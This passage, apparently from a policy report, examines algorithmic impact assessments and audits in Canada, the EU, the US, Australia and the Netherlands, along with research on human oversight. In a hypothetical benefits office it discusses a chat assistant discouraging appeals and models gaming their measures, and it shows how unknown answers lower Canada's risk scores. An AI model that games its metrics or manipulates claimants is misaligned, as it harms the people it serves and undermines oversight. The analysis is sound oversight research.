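People who phone may also be more determined to appeal, so the office could print the phone number first on a random half of its decision letters and the assistant's address first on the other half. If fewer people in the assistant-first group appealed, differences in determination could not easily explain it. However, many people would ignore the order, so the difference would be smaller and the owner would need more letters to detect it.

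A lower appeal rate may only mean that the assistant explained correct decisions well. To check, the owner can have a caseworker re-examine 50 reduced payments where the claimant asked the assistant about appealing and then did not appeal. If the office had got 15 of the 50 wrong, the assistant's high ratings would not be good evidence that it had served claimants well. She could also phone those claimants and ask whether they had known the deadline. She would learn more from that than from asking whether they were happy with the chat.

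Complaints are less useful for counting cases, because people who trusted bad advice may not realize they have anything to complain about. Someone else may notice, such as a daughter who finds the letter after the deadline or an adviser at a local charity who has seen three similar cases. The owner can ask such charities every few months whether their clients mention the assistant. She can also check whether people who complain about missed deadlines had used the assistant, even if they blame the post or themselves. Each complaint still gives her a conversation to read from beginning to end.

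## Answering the questionnaire and scoring the risk

An owner who has stated a purpose, listed harms and planned some checks usually has to fit all of it into a standard form. In Canada the answers also add up to a score, which determines the safeguards a federal department must adopt before it uses the system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* makes the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme responsible for completing the form, unless the head of the department names someone else. Like a system owner, this official is responsible for a service, but is much more senior and may well hand the form to an analyst.

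### From answers to an impact level

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat asks 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning what the department is doing to reduce the risk.

| Part of the form | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
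| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

A department with at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 of 77) takes 15% off its risk points. Every department then divides its risk points by 169 to find the impact level. A result of up to 25% is Level I (little or no impact), 26–50% is Level II (moderate), 51–75% is Level III (high) and above 75% is Level IV (very high).

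Suppose a Canadian federal department ran the benefits office, and full and correct answers about the flagging model came to 88 risk points.

| Situation | Points | Share of 169 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner knows every answer | 88 | 52% | III |
| Owner cannot answer questions worth 8 points | 80 | 47% | II |
| Owner knows every answer and has 62 or more mitigation points | 74.8 | 44% | II |

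The first two rows describe the same model. In the second, the owner could not find out whether the model keeps learning in use, how hard it is to interpret, or who collected its training data. She followed the official instruction to choose the lowest-scoring option when the answer is unknown.

The change of level alters what the directive requires. In the 2023 version, a human must make the final decision at Level III, whereas a Level II system may decide without direct human involvement. Level III also requires approval from the deputy head, the department's most senior official, and staff must complete training courses. Level II does not require this approval, and it requires written documentation instead of courses. The department must notify clients at both levels, but it must publish a plain-language description of the system only at Level III. Both levels require at least one expert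 reviewer, according to guidance from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2025).

The Secretariat has since amended the directive. Its draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2024), kept the requirements for a human decision and the deputy head's approval at Level III. For Level II, it proposed that the assistant deputy minister give approval and that staff take part in quality assurance and be able to override the system. Under either text, a benefits office with 80 points could let the model reduce a payment before anyone had looked at the claim, but with 88 points a caseworker would have to make that decision.

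### When not knowing lowers the score

The rule about unknown answers is defensible. Departments first complete the form at the start of the design phase, when many answers are unknown because nobody has built the system yet. They must complete it again before the system goes live, and can correct the score then. The rule is also cautious on the mitigation questions, where choosing the lowest option makes the 15% deduction harder to get.

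When the system comes from a vendor, though, the owner may know no more at the second attempt than at the first. Questions about the algorithm and the data account for up to 70 of the 169 risk points, and they cover much of what vendors have refused to tell city governments. If the vendor discloses less, the owner can therefore end up with a lower score and fewer safeguards, and pressing the vendor for answers may only raise her score.

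The form corrects for this a little by asking whether the algorithm is a trade secret and whether it is difficult to explain. Three of the risk questions also let the owner answer "unsure" or "unknown", including one on whether the training data represent the department's clients. The directive reserves the government's right to examine proprietary software, but for purposes such as a specific audit or investigation, so an owner who only wants to complete the form may not be able to rely on it.

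Eight missing points would move a project with a true score of 86 to 93 from Level III to Level II, but would not change the level of a project with 110 points. The owner can check whether unknown answers affect her project's level by scoring the form twice, once with the lowest-scoring option for each unknown answer and once with the highest. If both scores give the same level, she can go ahead with the launch and keep asking for the missing answers. If they don't, she has a good reason to delay the launch or adopt the stricter safeguards.

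The deduction for mitigation has a similar cutoff, where going from 61 to 62 mitigation points moves the office from Level III down to Level II. The office could reach 62 without consulting anybody, since consultations are worth only 10 points. It could also answer "no" to whether it monitors the system's performance, because the mitigation questions are worth less than two points each on average and it has 15 to spare. The points come largely from records, privacy measures and rights of appeal, which are useful but don't make a model less likely to game its measure.

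Kaye (2024) reports in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* that the Secretariat set the points for each question by judging its significance relative to the others. Neither 52% nor 44% is therefore the chance that something will go wrong. The questions on data can add slightly more points than all the questions on impact. A system that draws on several databases to do something harmless could therefore outscore one that uses a single database and can stop someone's income.

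### What the questions would bring out

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of the questions as of spring 2025. The count below includes a question only if an honest, ordinary answer would probably mention the failure.

| Failure | Questions that would bring it out | Closest wording |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | 5 | "changes in system performance over time" |
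| Specification gaming | 0 | "trade-offs between client interests and program objectives" |
| Manipulation | 0 | "equality, dignity, privacy, and autonomy" |

The five questions on distribution shift ask whether the algorithm keeps learning in use, whether the training data represent the clients, how the department handles outdated data, whether it regularly retrains the model or reviews the rules, and whether it monitors performance. Three others ask about logs of model changes, which would help someone investigate after a vendor's update. An owner who answers them all carefully will at least have thought about changing conditions.

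But several of the questions need only a yes or a no. The benefits manager could truthfully say that she monitors performance because she checks the number of flags every month, although that number gave little sign of the trouble after the casual-income rule. The form has a question about what the department does with monitoring results, but none about what the department measures.

The form has no question about specification gaming, though some of its questions come close. The owner must describe the clients' needs, say how effectively the system will meet them, and list her performance targets with the improvement she expects. She does not have to say whether the targets could improve while the needs went unmet. The word "proxies" appears in a question about discrimination, where it means variables that stand in for a protected characteristic such as race. Another question is about whether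 malicious people might exploit the system, which concerns fraud by people rather than a model finding its own shortcut.

The question about trade-offs gives owners the best chance to report the problem. An owner who already understood the problem could answer that each abandoned appeal saves the office a phone call, but other owners would more likely write about speed and accuracy.

The form covers manipulation even less. The owner gives a single rating, on a four-point scale, for the *decision's* effect on autonomy, equality, dignity and privacy. That rating would cover a reduced payment, but not a conversation that talks someone out of appealing against it. The owner also reports whether the model is generative and whether the system personalises content. These answers would identify a chatbot, but neither leads to a question about how the chatbot influences people.

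### A completed form

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* show how the department answered an older version of the form. Its model deals with employment-insurance claims that may need recalculating because of new information. About 300,000 recalculations come up each year, and the number passed 1.7 million during the pandemic. The model predicts whether each one would raise the claimant's benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close the claims with no predicted change and have its officers work on the others.

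The system scored 30 points and was rated Level I, which required no peer review or staff training. Eighteen of the 30 points came from questions about data, such as whether the model uses personal information. The department rated the possible effect on claimants' finances "little to no impact", which added one point. It wrote that the model accurately identifies claims with no change "at a rate of 90%", and that in the worst case a claimant owed a higher benefit would be placed in the no-change group.

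The 90% figure could mean that 90% of the claims in the no-change group belong there. Closing 100,000 of them would then wrongly close 10,000, including some for people who are owed money. Or it could mean that the model correctly identifies 90% of the claims that need no change, which leaves open how many others it closes by mistake. A reader needs the first figure to judge the harm, and an owner could ask for it without knowing how the model works.

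The department answered "No trade-offs" when asked about trade-offs between clients' interests and the programme's objectives, but its own worst case is one. Closing more claims without a recalculation shrinks the backlog faster but leaves more underpaid people without their money. The backlog figure would look equally good whether or not the closed claims had been recalculated.

Other answers hardly address the questions. The same paragraph about reducing the backlog and easing officers' workload appears as the answer to six of them, including the two questions about why the effects on people's rights, and on their dignity and autonomy, would be small.

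The form does include one very good safeguard, a manual check by officers of a random sample of claims in the no-change group, which could help the department find people the model missed. But the form does not give the sample size or the error rate at which the department would stop using the model. It also relies on claimants to ask about their files, though someone who doesn't know she is owed money has little reason to ask.

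The respondent was a senior economic analyst in the benefits branch, so these answers are fairly close to what a system owner might write, although the department built the model itself and could consult the developers. A single form can't show how common such answers are. The department's older version of the form also had only one of the five questions on distribution shift, the one about outdated data, and the department answered "yes".

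### Requirements in the EU, the United States and Australia

The EU's AI Act calls its version a fundamental rights impact assessment. Marchetti (2026), in *European Union*, explains that public bodies that use high-risk AI must complete one, and so must some private users, such as companies that provide public services. The duty has not started yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the obligations for the relevant systems, which include many used in public services, now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

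Article 27 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the organisation to describe the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will do so, who may be affected, the specific risks of harm to them, the human oversight, and what happens if the harm occurs. The organisation must update the description when any of this changes. An owner could list all three kinds of alignment failure under "specific risks of harm", but the article does not prompt her to consider any of them. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital-rights campaign group EDRi, notes that organisations may refer to their data protection assessments, and warns that this could narrow the exercise to privacy. An assessment limited to privacy might miss an assistant that discourages appeals but handles personal data properly.

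In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 gave federal agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must complete an assessment that states the purpose and expected benefit, considers whether the data and model are suitable, and includes a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system. The memorandum also requires testing before launch and monitoring afterwards. An agency could still support the expected benefit with a figure such as the number of calls avoided.

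In Australia, the accountable use case owner is responsible for the assessment. The Digital Transformation Agency's assessment tool begins with the purpose, the expected benefits and an initial risk rating. Further questions follow Australia's AI ethics principles, including fairness, reliability and contestability, and the reliability questions cover data, testing and monitoring. The clearest language about alignment is in a separate technical standard. The agency's *Monitor* says that changes in a system's environment and inputs can make it perform worse, and that monitoring should reveal outputs that "misalign with its intended purpose". That standard is mainly for the people who build and maintain systems, so a non-specialist owner, such as a claims manager, may never read it.

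| | Who must complete it | Purpose and measure | Changed conditions | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Senior official in charge of the programme, or a named substitute | Asks for needs and targets, not whether they match | Five questions | Only as part of "autonomy" |
| EU, from December 2027 | Public bodies and some private users | Asks how the system serves its intended purpose | Update when the facts change | Only if the owner thinks of it |
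| United States | Federal agency | Asks for expected benefit, with metrics or other analysis | Monitoring is compulsory | Only if the agency thinks of it |
| Australia | Agency, through its accountable use case owner | Asks for purpose and expected benefits | Questions on data, testing and monitoring | No section of its own |

The office's chat assistant might not need an assessment under some of these rules. The Canadian directive covers systems that make administrative decisions or related assessments about clients, and an assistant that only answers claimants' questions arguably does neither. Public Services and Procurement Canada did assess an AI assistant, at Level II, but that assistant advises the staff who settle pay cases. The EU's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who is eligible for benefits and whether to reduce or reclaim them, and the American definition also depends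 on decisions. All three would probably cover the flagging model, depending on how much weight caseworkers give to its flags. The assistant is therefore easier to leave out than the flagging model, even though it is more likely to manipulate people.

### The case for a standard form

With a questionnaire, unlike a free discussion, every Canadian department answers the same questions, so a missing answer is easy to spot and an official can compare two similar systems. The score also determines some requirements, so a manager under pressure to launch cannot decide that a Level III system needs no training courses.

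The strongest argument for the assessments may be that they are published. Canadian agencies had published 22 when Kaye wrote, nearly half of them from the immigration department. For William Tao, an immigration lawyer she interviewed, they are the main public source of information on the automated systems that affect his clients. With one assessment, the department also released an analysis of how a triage tool affected different groups. Tao and other lawyers learned from it that travel history, medical requests and country of origin influence how the tool sorts applicants. A published form gives a starting point to outside readers with different clients, who may notice what the system's owner misses.

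The Secretariat recommends completing the form with a team whose members together understand the clients, the business process, the data and the design of the system. It also tells departments to involve their privacy office, lawyers and diversity specialists, but does not tell them to involve someone who can test a model. Two officials who oversee the form told Kaye that assessments improve when people from several disciplines take part. Their view carries some weight because they have seen many assessments, but they did not offer a measured comparison.

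A team also needs time. The older online version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* had about 80 questions and a stated minimum time of 35 minutes, or less than half a minute per question. That is enough time to tick boxes, but not for a caseworker and an engineer to work out how the assistant might wear people down.

Repeat assessments are supposed to catch what the first one missed. The Secretariat acknowledges that risks are "difficult to fully anticipate" during development, and it requires departments to review the form on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes. It suggests more frequent reviews for systems that serve many people or work in fast-changing conditions. These rules are sound, but they could miss some changes. The casual-income rule would change neither the functionality nor the scope of the flagging model, and a vendor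 might update the model without telling anyone. If the next scheduled review were a year away, any resulting errors could go unnoticed until then. The owner can avoid this by listing other events in the assessment that would trigger a review, such as a change in benefit rules, a large local layoff, or ten or fewer correct flags in a sample of 50.

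## What audits and pilots of completed assessments found

The employment-insurance form shows how one Canadian department answered, but it is weak evidence of how others would. Auditors and researchers have reviewed batches of assessments and registers, and members of a Dutch project sat with people while they filled in their assessments. Few of the people involved were system owners like the claims manager, and most of the reviewers checked whether the paperwork was complete.

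### Seventeen assessments and their template

In October 2023 a presidential order gave nine US federal agencies 90 days to assess the risks of AI in the parts of the economy they oversee, such as water, energy and food. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, graded the 17 resulting assessments in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its analysts chose six activities from federal guidance on risk assessment, checked the list with experts, and judged whether each assessment had addressed each activity fully, partly or not at all.

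| Activity | Fully addressed, out of 17 | Did the official template ask for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the method | 15 | Yes |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 | Yes |
| Identify risks, including how likely each one is | 0 | Risks yes, likelihood no |
| Evaluate the level of risk from its likelihood and the size of the harm | 0 | No |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 | Yes |
| Match those precautions to risks | 0 | No |

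Only one assessment included the likelihood of its risks, and none measured both the likelihood and the size of a harm. Readers therefore could not tell which failures to expect soon and which might never happen, or decide which precaution to pay for first. Ten assessments did not connect their precautions to risks. Another mentioned multiple strategies for keeping a network reliable but did not name any.

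Most of the agencies told GAO that they had followed a template from the Department of Homeland Security, and their assessments had the same gaps as the template. That suggests people complete only the items on a form. But the missing activities may also be the hardest. Officials said there was little past data on AI failures in these sectors, and without it any estimate of likelihood is largely a guess.

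A second round could have helped distinguish between these explanations. The department's revised template of August 2024 asked agencies to match precautions to particular uses of AI, so a clear improvement there would have suggested that the old template was the obstacle. Agencies were due to finish that round by the end of January 2025, but the president revoked the order on 20 January, and GAO's grades cover only the first round.

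The grades are also weak evidence about alignment failures. The department's guidance divided risks into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures of design and implementation. Specification gaming and distribution shift would both fall under the last category, along with every other malfunction. An agency that wrote only about attackers could have received full marks on all six activities. Because the agencies were assessing whole sectors, they had no single system whose measure they could question, unlike the claims manager.

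### Ten Pentagon systems and five at the tax agency

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) reviewed how the Pentagon applies its own principles for responsible AI to uses including automatic target recognition and AI agents. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department in the summer of 2025 and asked each about one use. Six offices had identified operational risks and four had not, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Seven respondents said the system's outputs would be continuously monitored after deployment, and three did not know. Nine of the ten had nevertheless set up, or begun to set up, an oversight body in their guidance.

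GAO cautioned that ten cases cannot show how common these answers are in a department that had reported 378 uses of AI. Even if GAO had picked the ten at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share from about one in eight to three in four. It is also unclear what the four offices meant. One may have looked for risks and found none, while another may not have started looking.

The three "don't know" answers are easier to interpret. In each case, the person answering for a system could not say whether anyone would monitor it. The claims manager could find out with one email, and she needs to know because monitoring gives her a second chance to catch what the assessment missed.

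The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, the watchdog for the US tax agency (IRS), issued *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices* on 24 September 2026, according to Targeted News Service. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the IRS uses AI in hundreds of ways and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them. *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that, of five AI use cases, one had documents describing how staff had tested the data and four had no testing documents.

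Programme managers and data scientists told the inspectors that they had checked the data, and the inspectors accepted that staff were doing checks. The staff's managers agreed that better records would probably improve decisions about risk, but had not made them a priority. An unrecorded test is of little use to the next person who takes over the system, because they cannot see what it covered or repeat it after an update.

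IRS policy calls for independent reviews of every high-impact use of AI. The agency told the inspectors it would complete impact assessments for its existing high-impact uses by November 2026. The White House deadline for these assessments had passed in April.

Some systems are never assessed. GAO found in March 2026 that the IRS's inventory of AI uses left out several tools that IRS officials said the agency had contracted to help build criminal cases. More than a quarter of the listed uses had no information on how they would benefit the agency. An owner who has not written down the intended benefit has nothing to compare her measure with, so she would find it hard to notice specification gaming. A review of completed forms would also miss the unlisted tools, so it may make an organisation look better than it is.

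### The Dutch pilots

Utrecht University wrote the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA) for the Dutch interior ministry in 2021. A team of people with different jobs works through its four parts together and agrees on the answers. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) describes 15 pilots at 14 volunteer organisations, mostly municipalities and other public bodies. The Hague ran two, and one organisation had not quite finished. Supervisors from the university or from a government technology team led the discussions.

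The standard format was five hours, usually over two or three days, with half an hour beforehand to discuss the case and half an hour afterwards for feedback. Straatman and colleagues recommend four to eight participants, which means 20 to 40 hours of staff time. The stated minimum for Canada's older online form was 35 minutes. Five hours was ample for many of the Dutch cases, but some groups ran out of time, especially when they still had choices to make about the system.

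Before the sessions began, organisations often struggled to choose a system, because they could not always tell whether a technology was an algorithm or whether it affected a fundamental right. Several also wrongly assumed that FRAIA applied only to AI that the EU's AI Act defines as high-risk. Similar confusion could easily occur in the benefits office. If the flagging model had arrived as a "case prioritisation" feature in a new version of the claims software, the owner might never have thought to assess it. All the organisations wanted a short preliminary test, but someone would still have to recognise that the software might need it.

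Several organisations could not tell when they had answered a question well enough, because the form has no guidelines on this. Straatman and colleagues note that the right amount of detail depends on who will read the document and what decision it will inform. Some organisations had not considered this before they started. Deciding whether to launch a system requires different answers from setting a deadline for improving it.

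The groups also had little time to examine evidence. The government team's supervisors found many of the questions fairly superficial, and said there was often only time to discuss data quality or the algorithm's performance in the abstract. The university's supervisors thought the sessions could prompt more detailed work, but that doing it was the organisation's own job. Five hours of conversation could persuade somebody to check a system, but would not reveal that precision had halved or that a chatbot was leaving out rating links.

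Technical discussions went better when the outside developer attended. Developers could answer questions about how the algorithm worked, and organisations said afterwards that they understood their own system better. Straatman and colleagues suggest that this better understanding may help organisations identify risks. Several developers complained that the work took a lot of time and said they would have to charge the client for it. One described a catch-22, because early in a project too much is unsettled to give good answers.

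The groups found problems. In some pilots, no fundamental right was at stake, but participants raised ethical objections serious enough to take the case back to the people responsible. One participant said the process had exposed matters the organisation needed to act on, including some outside the project. The published account keeps the cases anonymous and does not describe these problems, so readers cannot tell whether any was an alignment failure.

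Volunteers probably gave a more favourable verdict than other organisations would have. The ministry first invited only municipalities, received too few applications, widened the invitation and still had trouble filling the places. Volunteers also chose their own cases, so they were less likely to pick a very risky or controversial algorithm. Chief information officers, privacy advisers, data ethics consultants and people in similar roles initiated the pilots. None had a title that suggests they ran a service, although department heads and users of the algorithms attended some sessions.

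Almost all the systems had already been built or were in use, so these groups mostly reviewed known systems, which is easier than anticipating how a new one will fail. The findings come from participants' feedback and the supervisors' observations, and the university in principle had no access to the completed forms. One feedback question was whether the project had any pitfalls that FRAIA had not revealed. Participants could name only pitfalls they had found some other way, so a "no" would be weak evidence that the group had missed nothing.

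### Government algorithms, hiring tools and a public register

In *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit checked nine algorithms against basic requirements for governance, data and models, privacy, ethics and IT security. Three met all the requirements. The court chose which algorithms to audit, so this proportion is not an estimate for the whole government. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the court asked 70 organisations which AI systems they had. They reported 433 and had not assessed the risks of more than half. More systems seem to go unassessed than to be assessed badly, which can happen when nobody asks the owner for an assessment.

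Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law on employers that use automated tools to screen candidates. These employers must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias, and they must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 students look for these documents at 391 employers. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices.

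The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Because the law leaves employers much discretion to decide whether their software counts, outsiders cannot tell whether an employer without an audit has no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the rule. The Dutch volunteers had a similar problem in deciding what was an algorithm, but a New York employer also saves money by deciding that its tool is exempt.

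A published audit of a hiring tool would not reveal most alignment failures. Its main result is an impact ratio, the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool picks 30% of the men and 30% of the women who apply, the ratio is 1, the best possible result, even if everyone it picks is bad at the job. The audit is an adequate check for discrimination, but it does not show whether the tool finds good employees, which is presumably what the employer bought it to do.

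Canada's federal AI register describes systems more broadly but in less depth. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) coded all 409 entries, from 42 departments and agencies, for information about the algorithm, the surrounding bureaucracy and the judgement left to staff. About 100 entries (24.4%) did not specify data practices, and others gave only a vague source, such as "internal documents". Entries rarely explained how staff learn to interpret the outputs or recognise failures.

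Das and colleagues found that the entries treated uncertainty in three ways. Some described a system as a pilot or an experiment. Others presented it as accurate and reliable, even when its task was error-prone, such as checking identity documents from images. A third group mentioned no errors, risks or limits. The percentages in the study are more reliable than its reading of tone, because the researchers do not count the entries in each group, and one of them did the first round of coding before the others discussed it, without measuring how well they agreed.

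Register entries are summaries, and a department may have written much more elsewhere. For example, the employment-insurance model is in the register, and its separate impact assessment described a worst case. The fields the researchers list include the system's data sources, capabilities and results, but none for its errors or for staff training. An official could fill in every field without indicating how the system might fail, so the omissions may reflect the form more than the official, as with the American template.

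### Complete forms and correct forecasts

None of these reviews compared the risks listed in the assessments with what went wrong over the next year or two. The reviewers mostly checked whether the assessments included certain content, and the Dutch pilots recorded what participants thought of the process. The grades are therefore not evidence of whether an owner foresaw the failures that later occurred.

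Suppose two managers assess the benefits office's chat assistant. The first describes her method, lists 12 risks with a likelihood and a precaution for each, and satisfies all six of GAO's activities, but none of the 12 risks occurs. The second writes half a page with no method or likelihoods, but warns that the assistant may discourage appeals, and it does. An auditor would prefer the first assessment, although the second would have been far more useful to claimants.

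GAO's insistence on likelihoods is still sensible, because a risk with a stated likelihood is a forecast that somebody can check. One common measure is the Brier score, the average over all the listed risks of

(p − o)²

where p is the stated likelihood and o is 1 if the failure happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Suppose that an owner lists 20 risks, gives each a 20% likelihood, and four of them happen. Her score is 0.16. A second owner with the same list gives five risks 60% and the other 15 only 5%. Three of the five happen and one of the 15, so her score is 0.107. Both expected about four failures, but the second owner had a much better idea of which ones. Had they both written "medium risk" throughout, nobody could have told them apart.

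One owner's score depends mostly on luck. If the single unlikely failure had not happened, the second owner's score would have been 0.062 instead of 0.107. Researchers would therefore need forecasts from many owners. They would also need to record which precautions the office took, because an owner who predicts a failure and persuades the vendor to prevent it will look wrong. A failure that nobody notices will count as one that never happened, which would penalise an owner who correctly predicted a hidden problem, such as claimants giving up their appeals. To avoid this, the researchers would need their own checks on the live system, such as reviews of unflagged claims or of reduced payments where nobody appealed.

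Canada would be a reasonable place to compare assessments with actual failures, since its departments already publish their completed forms. A researcher could ask each department for its complaints, appeals and error reviews, and have people who had not seen the forms list what went wrong. Many of the forms give no likelihoods for particular failures, so a first study might only be able to count how many of the failures appeared on the form at all, but that would still be more informative than grading the forms for completeness.

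### Lack of time, incentives and guidance

Much of the evidence supports the view that bad forms mostly reflect the conditions in which people fill them in. The American agencies had 90 days and a template that did not cover the missing parts. The IRS had data scientists who apparently did the checks but didn't write them up, so a lack of technical skill does not explain the empty files. In Canada, the rule on unknown answers can even reward owners with a lower score for not finding out.

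The Pentagon's offices were also short of help. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the division overseeing responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. A council for discussing such problems did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, a gap that included most of GAO's survey period. Officials at four of the ten components told GAO that collaboration could have helped with difficulties they met during the pause, according to EconoTimes. This does not prove that better support would have changed the four other answers, since an office with plenty of colleagues to consult can still overlook a risk.

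The Dutch pilots are the best test of the reply, although nobody designed them as one. The participants had volunteered and had hours set aside, and supervisors were there to explain the questions. People had useful discussions and found some real problems, which they might not have done alone with a form. Yet several organisations said afterwards that they would still want outside help interpreting the questions, judging whether an answer was complete, and deciding how seriously a system affected someone's rights. Better instructions could settle what counts as a complete answer, but judging severity takes experience, and explaining how the algorithm works takes information that often only the developer has.

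A box can be left empty for at least three reasons, each with a different remedy. If the claims manager hasn't had time to think about how the assistant might discourage appeals, her director can give her a free afternoon. If the form has no specific question about this, adding one may be enough. But if she doesn't know that the vendor trains the assistant to reduce calls, she could spend a week on the form and still leave the box empty.

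## Supervising the system once it is running

People can still catch a failure that nobody wrote on the assessment form if they watch the running system and act on what they see. In the benefits office, caseworkers check the model's flags one claim at a time, while the owner reads monthly totals and complaints. Psychologists have studied this kind of checking since the 1940s, but mostly with people in the caseworkers' position, such as radar operators, pilots and doctors, so their results need some adjustment before they apply to an owner.

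### Four ways that checking goes wrong

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, as a quick answer without looking for enough other evidence. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) distinguishes omission errors, where people fail to act because no alert came, from commission errors, where they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both in 1999 with students in a simple flight simulator. When an automated aid failed to announce an event, students who had the aid responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had the same instruments but no aid.

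*Complacency* develops when a system is usually right. People with several jobs to do look less often at the one that seems to need no attention, and each uneventful check makes the next seem less worthwhile. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people steered and managed fuel while an automated system watched the engine gauges. They caught about 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but 82% when its reliability kept changing. People who only had to watch the gauges did much better. The claims manager, who looks at the model's figures between staffing problems and budget meetings, may miss failures for the same reason.

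*Vigilance* falls because sustained attention is tiring and because people stop expecting rare events. In 1948 Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and 26% in the second. Rare events are easier to miss even without a long watch. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching pictures for a tool missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. Mackworth's result applies only loosely to an owner, who does not watch her system continuously for two hours. Wolfe's is more relevant, since she may read 30 normal monthly reports before an abnormal one.

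The last problem is loss of skill. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation takes over the routine work that keeps operators competent, but leaves them the hardest cases. Digital Health's *AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals* describes a Polish study of colonoscopy, the examination of the bowel with a camera. Before their centres introduced AI, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of unassisted examinations. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of unassisted examinations. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the true fall could be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The study compared two periods rather than randomly chosen doctors, so something else may have changed too.

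Caseworkers who investigate only flagged claims could similarly lose the ability to spot overpayments on their own. Reviewing some unflagged claims would keep them in practice, and the owner needs those reviews anyway to find what the model misses.

### Telling good from bad and raising the alarm

A checker who rejects many outputs may be perceptive or merely suspicious. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. *Sensitivity* is how well someone can tell faulty outputs from sound ones, and the *criterion* is how much evidence she needs before she raises an alarm. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. If H is the share of faulty outputs she flags and F the share of sound outputs she flags by mistake,

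d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where Z converts a proportion into a distance along a normal curve. A higher d′ means better sensitivity, and a higher c means more reluctance to raise an alarm.

Suppose the chat assistant gives 10,000 answers about deadlines and 100 are wrong. A caseworker with a respectable d′ of 2 could check them in any of these ways.

| Her approach | Wrong answers caught | Wrong answers missed | Correct answers flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
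|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag anything doubtful (c = 0) | 84 | 16 | 1,571 | 5% |
| Flag if fairly sure (c = 1) | 50 | 50 | 225 | 18% |
| Flag only if almost certain (c = 2) | 16 | 84 | 13 | 54% |

Telling her to "be more careful" only moves her to a higher row of the table. Because there are 99 correct answers for every wrong one, she either misses most of the wrong answers or flags so many correct ones that the wrong ones are hard to pick out. With a d′ of 4, she could catch 93 wrong answers and mistakenly flag about 61 correct ones. The office might raise her d′ to that level by showing the real deadline from the claimant's file beside each answer, so that she compares two dates instead of judging whether an answer sounds right.

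AI advice can also change how much evidence people need to reach a decision, without anyone noticing. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a theme was present in sets of 16 words, some with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy was similar with and without help. But people who received recommendations needed less evidence to say that the theme was present, and those who knew more about the task were no less affected. A caseworker who sees a flag might similarly need less evidence to decide that a claimant owes money, so more of the mistakes could be false accusations even if the total number stayed the same.

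Benk and Miller advise letting people explore the evidence without an AI recommendation, since people who did this did not differ significantly from people who had no AI. However, their estimated shift in criterion (0.09) was about half the shift among people given a plain recommendation (0.19), and the difference between the two shifts could be due to chance. The puzzles also had no consequences, and people without AI started with a very strict criterion, so a somewhat looser one was not necessarily worse.

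### Clinicians who followed biased advice

A randomised study published in JAMA in 2023 tested people who knew their field but were not AI specialists. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how Sarah Jabbour, Michael Sjoding, Jenna Wiens and colleagues gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants the records and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They saw some cases without AI, three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older.

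Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

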